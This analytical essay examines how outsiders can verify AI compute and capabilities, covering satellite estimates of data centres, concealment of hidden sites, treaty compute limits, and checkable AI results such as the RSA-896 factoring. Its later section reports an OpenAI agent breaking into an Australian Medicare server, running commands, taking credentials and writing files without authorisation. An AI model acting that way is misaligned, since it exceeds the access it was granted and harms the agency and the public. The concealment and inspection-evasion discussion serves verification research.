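Colossus 2 has five to six times as much power as Horinger but about 14 times as much compute, because Nvidia's newer chips do more computation per watt. New Carlisle has more power than Colossus 2 but about a quarter less compute. An analyst who estimated compute from the images alone, treating every megawatt as equal, would rank the two American sites in the wrong order and greatly understate Huawei's disadvantage.

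### What the image leaves open

In 1962, interpreters worked out a missile's range by measuring it, and a ballistic missile of that size has hardly any use except to destroy something far away. Equivalent measurements of a data centre indicate how much compute it has, but compute has many uses.

The same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for customers, and Huawei's documents describe the servers at Horinger as designed mainly for both. A moving fan shows that a building is operating, but not what its machines are doing. Epoch AI also warns that its figures are for capacity, which a site may not fully use, and that a site may divide its chips among many customers and tasks.

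An image also cannot identify the models or show how capable they are. A developer with more compute can train a larger model, so a data centre's size is some evidence of what is possible. But better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability, so an unchanged data centre could produce a much more capable model a year later, whereas an SS-4 missile photographed in 1962 would still have had the same range.

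It can be just as hard to find out who is using a site, because the owner could rent it to a competitor without any visible change to the roof. Epoch AI lists three users of Colossus 2, based on company announcements and filings: SpaceXAI, its competitor Anthropic, and Cursor, which makes programming tools. According to Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, Anthropic's agreements to rent computing capacity are dated May 2026 in the S-1. At another large site, in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI changed the listed owner of the chips in October 2026 from the data-centre company VNET to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and marked the new name as speculative.

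Compute researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images were of limited use for tracking the spread of compute, because it was hard to determine power consumption or the number and type of chips from them. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that the images cannot show chips indoors, but argues that they can be used to check construction and broadly estimate capacity. Epoch AI's work supports the Federation's view on power, but the Wuhu revision supports Heim and Pilz's view on chips.

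Even a perfect estimate of Horinger's compute would not show that Huawei had done anything wrong, because no treaty limits the size of an AI data centre. Kennedy, by contrast, had publicly warned against missiles in Cuba before the U-2 photographed them.

### Finding undeclared sites

Epoch AI knew where to look for Horinger and Colossus 2. Its searches often begin with a news report, such as a New York Times mention of Amazon data centres in Mississippi. Epoch AI knew the county, found a large area of cleared land there in satellite images, and recognised the buildings by comparing them with an Amazon site in Indiana. It estimates that its database covered 46 percent of the world's deployed AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. Most of the rest is probably not secret, since Epoch AI concentrates on large sites and many smaller ones attract little attention.

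Finding a site that somebody wants to hide is harder, and the difficulty depends mainly on the site's size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) considers sites with 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100-equivalents. The largest draws about 10 MW and needs cooling towers or big water-cooled chillers, although it could fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building would stand out. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chillers as hospitals and hotels. One with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

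Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection by satellite at about 10 MW. This rests largely on one test, in which Joshua Clymer's image classifier recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it, a small sample. The test measured how often the classifier recognised real data centres, but someone searching a whole country would also need to know how many factories and warehouses it wrongly flagged. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can reliably find even very large data centres without already knowing where they are.

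Thermal images may help identify data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest looking for buildings whose temperature stays within a narrow range all day, because data centres run their chips and cooling constantly. SatVu, a British company that sells thermal images, launched a satellite in March 2026 that can distinguish features about 3.5 metres across. In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, the company advertises that it can see when a data centre starts running, sometimes weeks before the owner announces it. Detecting activity at a known data centre is easier than picking one out among other warm buildings, and Scher and Thiergart think satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds.

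Electricity records have a similar weakness. Unlike most offices, a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, but so does an aluminium smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States. A 10 MW load is large enough for a utility to notice, but investigators would need the utility's cooperation to see the records, and a government hiding the site could refuse it.

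Images taken during construction may show more, because land clearing, foundations and new power lines are visible before a roof covers the equipment. Images of the unfinished floor may even show how many rows of racks the owner plans to install. Scher and Thiergart suggest searching for buried data centres with the methods governments already have for detecting underground construction. A developer could avoid producing much of this evidence by taking over an existing building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats visible and infrared images mainly as a way to choose suspect sites for inspection.

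A developer could also disguise the cooling. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet Epoch AI says one can hold tens of thousands of the company's AI chips. Amazon was not trying to hide them, so a government trying to conceal a data centre could presumably do at least as well for a while, although Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, with active concealment, nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The upper figure exceeds Epoch AI's central estimate for Horinger.

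Another option is to spread the chips out. Horinger's compute would fill 81 sites of 1,000 H100-equivalents, each with cooling much like a hotel's. Training one model across them would be slower and harder than in a single building, because the chips have to exchange large amounts of data. Methods that need less communication are reducing this disadvantage. But each site would also need its own building and power connection, and staff would have to maintain them all, so more people would have a chance to notice.

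### If states agreed a limit

When a rule limits how many of something a data centre may have, counting them in a photograph can give strong evidence of a violation, even if nobody knows what the computers are doing. Musk's AI company, then called xAI, was offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at the first Colossus data centre in Memphis in 2024. Photographs taken from an aeroplane in the spring of 2025 showed 35. The Federation of American Scientists calls this a clear violation. The company began removing turbines after public complaints, and a satellite image from October 2025 shows 12, fewer than the 15 permanent turbines the authorities had approved by then.

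Counting turbines was harder for Colossus 2, which draws power from a plant across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi. Campaign groups sued in April 2026, alleging that xAI was running turbines there without permits. They believed there were 33. The state regulator later confirmed 46, and Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. xAI may have added some between the counts. Photographs could not resolve the main issue in the lawsuit, which was whether the turbines needed permits.

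States could agree a limit on compute, so that a data centre's size alone could breach the agreement. Among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, one by Andrea Miotti and colleagues would forbid systems faster than 10¹⁹ operations a second, and one by Anthony Aguirre would set the limit at 10²⁰. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger can perform 1.6 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations a second, and its 90 percent range for the site's compute corresponds to about 0.7 to 2.8 × 10²⁰. If the limits applied to a whole site, Horinger would be far over Miotti's across that whole range, but could be above or below Aguirre's. Colossus 2, at 2.2 × 10²¹, would have about 22 times the compute Aguirre's limit allows. The agreement would have to specify the type of calculation, since chips like these perform roughly half as many operations a second with 16-bit numbers as with 8-bit numbers.

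Other proposals limit the total number of operations used to train a model, which an image cannot measure. The strict limits in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. If Horinger's chips ran at 40 percent of their peak speed, they would perform 10²⁴ operations in a little over four hours, 10²⁵ in less than two days, and 10²⁷ in about six months. Satellite images could show that the site was able to exceed such a limit, but not that it had done so.

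An accused government might also dispute the picture. Software can now fabricate a convincing satellite image, but doubters can compare photographs of the same place from several commercial operators, including Airbus, Planet Labs and Vantor.

A limit on electrical power would be the easiest to check from above, because nobody would have to guess which chips are inside. Given Epoch AI's margin of error, a site's estimated power would have to be about 1.4 times the limit before an accuser could be roughly 90 percent sure of a breach. The limit would also apply to large data centres that have nothing to do with AI, unless the agreement exempted them and somebody checked the exemptions. It would favour whoever had the best chips, since 100 MW at Colossus 2 provides about two and a half times as much compute as 100 MW at Horinger.

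## AI evidence that outsiders can check for themselves

A satellite image can indicate how many chips a data centre could run, but it can't show what the AI systems running on them have done or could do. Three cases from 2026 raised that question, and outsiders had to take much more on trust in some than in others. In September, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic published the answer to a calculation, which anyone with a laptop can check. In December, Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced a discovery that almost no outsiders can check. Australians learned in September that an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks with little supervision, had entered a government server in June without the server's owners noticing.

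### The factors of RSA-896

Factoring a number means finding smaller whole numbers that multiply to give it. RSA, a widely used encryption method, is safe only while nobody can factor the very large numbers it relies on. RSA Laboratories published a list of such numbers as a public challenge. PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored one of them, RSA-896, on 19 September 2026 using the company's model Claude. AI agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors and ran it on idle machines.

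Factors are much harder to find than to check. Someone trying to factor 8,633 by dividing it by each prime number in turn would fail 23 times before reaching 89, which works because

89 × 97 = 8,633.

RSA-896 is a 270-digit number with two prime factors of 135 digits each. Finding them by dividing by each prime in turn would take more than 10¹³² attempts, and even the much faster methods that exist need a great deal of computing. Someone who already has the two factors can check them with one multiplication. By hand, this would take 135 × 135 = 18,225 single-digit multiplications, which is tedious but not difficult, and a laptop does it in a fraction of a second.

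Anyone can check the factors of RSA-896 by multiplying them, without having to trust a chain of experts and leaders as people did in 1962. A layman may not understand how the software found the factors but can understand why the multiplication proves them correct, and no one can plausibly deny the result.

This works only because Anthropic did not choose the number. Anyone can multiply two large primes and then announce the factors of the product. RSA Laboratories had published RSA-896 years earlier and said it had destroyed the hard drive of the computer that generated the challenge numbers, so that no record of the answers existed. A determined sceptic would still have to trust RSA Laboratories' account of destroying the drive.

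The factors also do not show how Weis obtained them. A research team had factored an 829-bit number in 2020, before AI coding agents existed, so a team with enough processors could perhaps have factored this 896-bit one without Claude. The evidence for Claude's contribution is Weis's account. The factors do not show who else can factor numbers of this size, either. Eric Lu of the company Cognition had factored an 862-bit number 16 days earlier with its Devin agent, so at least two groups were close to the same level, and an intelligence agency could have passed it years ago without saying so. Weis concluded that many organisations with large numbers of graphics processors could now break 1024-bit keys. That is a reasonable extrapolation, but outsiders cannot check it by multiplication as they can check the factors.

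Few AI results are as easy to check as the attack on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes this attack, which greatly weakened HAWK, and an improved attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The company published both in July, and the cryptographer Matthew Green compared them in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026). The HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so Anthropic could send out the code and let anyone confirm that it recovers keys and signs messages of their choosing. The AES attack is a subtler speed-up, and checking it takes more expertise. A proof written in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step, can help, but Green points out that human experts often still have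 to check that the theorem has been stated correctly.

HAWK's designers withdrew their scheme the day after Anthropic published an attack on it. They had more reason than anyone to look for a mistake in the attack, so their withdrawal confirmed it better than a neutral expert's praise would have.

### A warning without an exhibit

On 2 December 2026 three American government bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that American companies had made discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in current use. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the three bodies jointly said there was no immediate and widespread threat, but a separate NSA notice that day called the discoveries "a significant threat". Both statements could be true, since a weakness can endanger secrets that must be kept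 for decades without endangering anyone this month, but readers could not tell whether that was the explanation. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets.

Anthropic and OpenAI tried to clear this up three days later in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. The companies named no algorithm, withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and said they had consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when.

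The next day, in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) took the statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic catastrophe was imminent. In *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, Constantin (2026) reported that the statement confirmed the reason for the NSA's warning. Neither writer could examine the discovery, so both relied on the companies' description of it.

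The companies had a good reason for secrecy, because criminals and foreign governments could use a published method before everyone had replaced the affected systems. But the secrecy left outsiders with nothing to test. Stevenson's opponents could at least have gone to the villages he named, whereas cryptographers cannot look for mistakes in an attack on an unnamed algorithm. The usual reassurance that no expert has found fault with the evidence therefore means very little here.

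The best corroboration came from Britain. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* that the country's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the United States, had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The strength of this confirmation depends on what the Americans gave the British. Mathematicians who receive a complete method can test it without trusting the sender, whereas the Air Ministry's interpreters in 1962 had to be told where and when their photographs were taken. If the British received only a summary, they were closer to Macmillan's position. The agency called the discovery valid, which suggests that it had seen enough to judge, but the public has to trust the agency on that too.

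The two companies do not necessarily corroborate each other, because the statement does not say that they found the same weaknesses. Both moved their switch to the newer standards forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. This is expensive, so it is some evidence that they believe what they said. But they would have had to switch eventually, and both benefit commercially from a reputation for powerful models.

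The company could have proved more without publishing the method. A sceptic could create a new key, publish the public half and choose a message, and the company could then forge the sceptic's signature on it. As with RSA-896, the main advantage would be that someone other than the company set the problem. But the test would reveal which algorithm was weak and show rival researchers where to look. It would also work only if the attack was fast enough to carry out, which is doubtful given the assurance that there was no immediate threat.

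An easier option was to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the written method, but the joint statement does not include one. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a text. It changes completely if one letter of the text changes, and nobody can recover the text from it. Once the affected systems had been replaced, the company could publish the method, and anyone could use the fingerprint to confirm that the method had existed in December 2026. Until then, the fingerprint would prove only that the company had written something down.

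### The file on the Medicare server

In the Australian case, OpenAI had asked an experimental model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from another agency, the model turned to a statistics website run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It got into the system and retrieved both public and non-public data.

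Services Australia did not notice the breach. OpenAI found it while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", a review it had begun after another incident in July. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August but did not email Services Australia until 10 September, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff opened the email the next day, twelve weeks after the breach.

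According to the email, the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. It had read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server and read it back. OpenAI offered "supporting evidence". Two sets of records might therefore exist: OpenAI's log of what the agent did and any traces the agent left on the server.

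The test file was potentially the best evidence. If Services Australia found a file matching the description and dated 19 June, it would have strong reason to believe the rest of the email, because hardly anyone except the intruder could have known about it. On 15 September the agency's testers confirmed that the vulnerability existed, which showed that somebody could have got in, but not that OpenAI's agent had.

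Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September. He said in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) that the agent had accessed non-public files and that, according to advice from Services Australia, it had also written files to an internal server. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, was helping with a forensic investigation. Services Australia had received OpenAI's email two weeks earlier, so it is unclear how much of its advice came from its own records.

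A reporter soon questioned whether there had been a break-in. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, wrote that neither side had released the agent's activity logs. Archived copies of the website, which did not depend on either side's account, showed that the site's own code directed visitors to a server address that required no password. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said it was unclear whether this was "a hack in the normal sense of the term".

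OpenAI gave a fuller account on 28 September. It said the model had run commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and written files, all without authorisation (Gibson, 2026, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*). Weak security may explain how the agent got in, but an ordinary visitor following a website's links does not run commands on its server, so the new account resolved most of the doubt about whether this was an intrusion. It also contradicted the email of 10 September, which had reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. OpenAI may have learned more in those 18 days, but anyone who had relied on its first account would have been misinformed.

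The most important witness was thus the company responsible, and its admission was credible because it was so damaging. OpenAI apologised for both the access and the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had to answer for the incident before Australian lawmakers on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). A layman could easily understand the accusation, even if specialists disagreed about the word "hack", as diplomats in 1962 had disagreed about "defensive".

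If OpenAI had kept quiet, the Australians might never have known. Even if they had found the file themselves, they could have had difficulty connecting it with OpenAI. OpenAI's agents had used other companies' browsing and download services when collecting data from another Australian agency, and a server's log may record only the address of the service. *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's review of the incident, acknowledges that AI developers "have the greatest visibility of their models' capabilities, behaviours and emerging risks". It recommends that the government consider requiring developers to report such incidents within a fixed time. That requirement would help with companies that obey the law, but not with a foreign project whose existence its government denies.

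### What a government could show about a rival's project

Suppose a government believed that a rival had secretly built a dangerous AI model, and wanted to convince other countries using output it had intercepted. The most persuasive output would be something that experts agreed no publicly known system could have made, such as the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit challenge number. Anyone could check the factors, but they would show only that somebody had factored the number, and the obvious suspect would be the government presenting them. Such a result would therefore support a claim about a government's own capability much better than an accusation against a rival.

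The accuser would therefore have to link the output to the rival, perhaps through a digital signature or a trace on a victim's computer. It would also have to explain where it got the output. Even if it refused, the rival could search its own records for the same text and work out which machine or account the accuser was watching.

A stolen copy of the model would be much stronger evidence than a single output. Adenauer thought in 1962 that a captured Soviet ship full of weapons would convince the world, and a captured model would have a similar advantage, since independent experts could test it on problems of their own. But the rival could say that the accuser had trained the model. Releasing it for everyone to test would also give a dangerous system to anyone who wanted it, so the accuser would probably let only a small group of experts examine it, and everybody else would have to trust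 them. The rival would also learn that someone had broken into its best-protected computers.

Internal documents could reveal a project's purpose, which outputs and photographs cannot. A budget, a training plan or an order to hide the work from inspectors would be substantial evidence of intent. Text is easy to forge, especially now that language models can imitate any office's style, but outsiders can sometimes authenticate an email. Many mail servers add a cryptographic signature to outgoing messages, and anyone with the sender's public key can check that the signed text has not been changed. Unless someone stole the key, a valid signature is strong evidence that the message passed through the rival's server. It does not show that the writer was correct or honest, and a careful rival could leave its internal mail unsigned.

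Documents can also expose whoever supplied them. A project that suspects a leak can give each recipient a slightly different wording, so that publishing the exact text identifies the source. Publishing a paraphrase would protect the source but remove the signature and the details that outsiders might have checked. The US government faced a similar choice when it cut the place names off the photographs it gave to newspapers.

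An insider could explain the documents and answer questions about them. An engineer who had worked on the model could describe its training and abilities to sceptical specialists for days, and it would be hard for a fabricator to stay consistent for that long. A false witness is still possible, though. Curveball was an engineer too, and in 1961 the CIA supplied a false insider, the pilot in Miami. A witness who testifies openly may endanger relatives at home and can never again report from inside the project. If the government hides the witness, its audience has to trust the government instead. Even anonymous testimony could identify the witness if only a few dozen people knew the facts.

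An inspection like the one Stevenson proposed for the missile sites would let other countries check an accusation for themselves. Inspectors at a data centre could count chips, read electricity meters, interview staff and examine the records of training runs. The main weakness is that software is much easier to move than a missile. Staff could copy an AI model onto portable drives, delete the original and show the inspectors a less capable one, leaving no convoy or bulldozed ground for an aircraft to photograph. Finding nothing would then settle as little as the empty bunkers at Taji did. By requesting an inspection, the accuser would also reveal to its rival which building it had identified, although it could disguise this by asking to visit several.

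The rival could refuse inspection, as Castro did. Refusal would look suspicious, but a state has legitimate reasons to keep foreigners away from its most valuable chips and code. A review by Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet suggests a less confrontational option, in which Australia would explore placing officials and technical staff inside leading AI companies. Staff who work there for months would be harder to deceive than inspectors who visit for a day, but a secret project would be the least likely to accept them.

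These weaknesses and Green's caution about Lean proofs are reasons to doubt that any one exhibit could be as convincing about an AI project as people remember the photographs being about the missiles. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways of checking what states do with AI chips, including security features built into the chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. States would then not have to rely on any one method.

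Chaudoin and Lim's formula shows how much more persuasive several sources could be than one. Suppose a neutral government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the secret project exists, and expects each source to be right 70 percent of the time. One source should raise its estimate to about 37 percent, a second independent source to 58 percent and a third to 76 percent. But the accuser would have to show that the document, the witness and the intercepted output did not all come from the same informant, which would be hard to do without revealing something about its sources.
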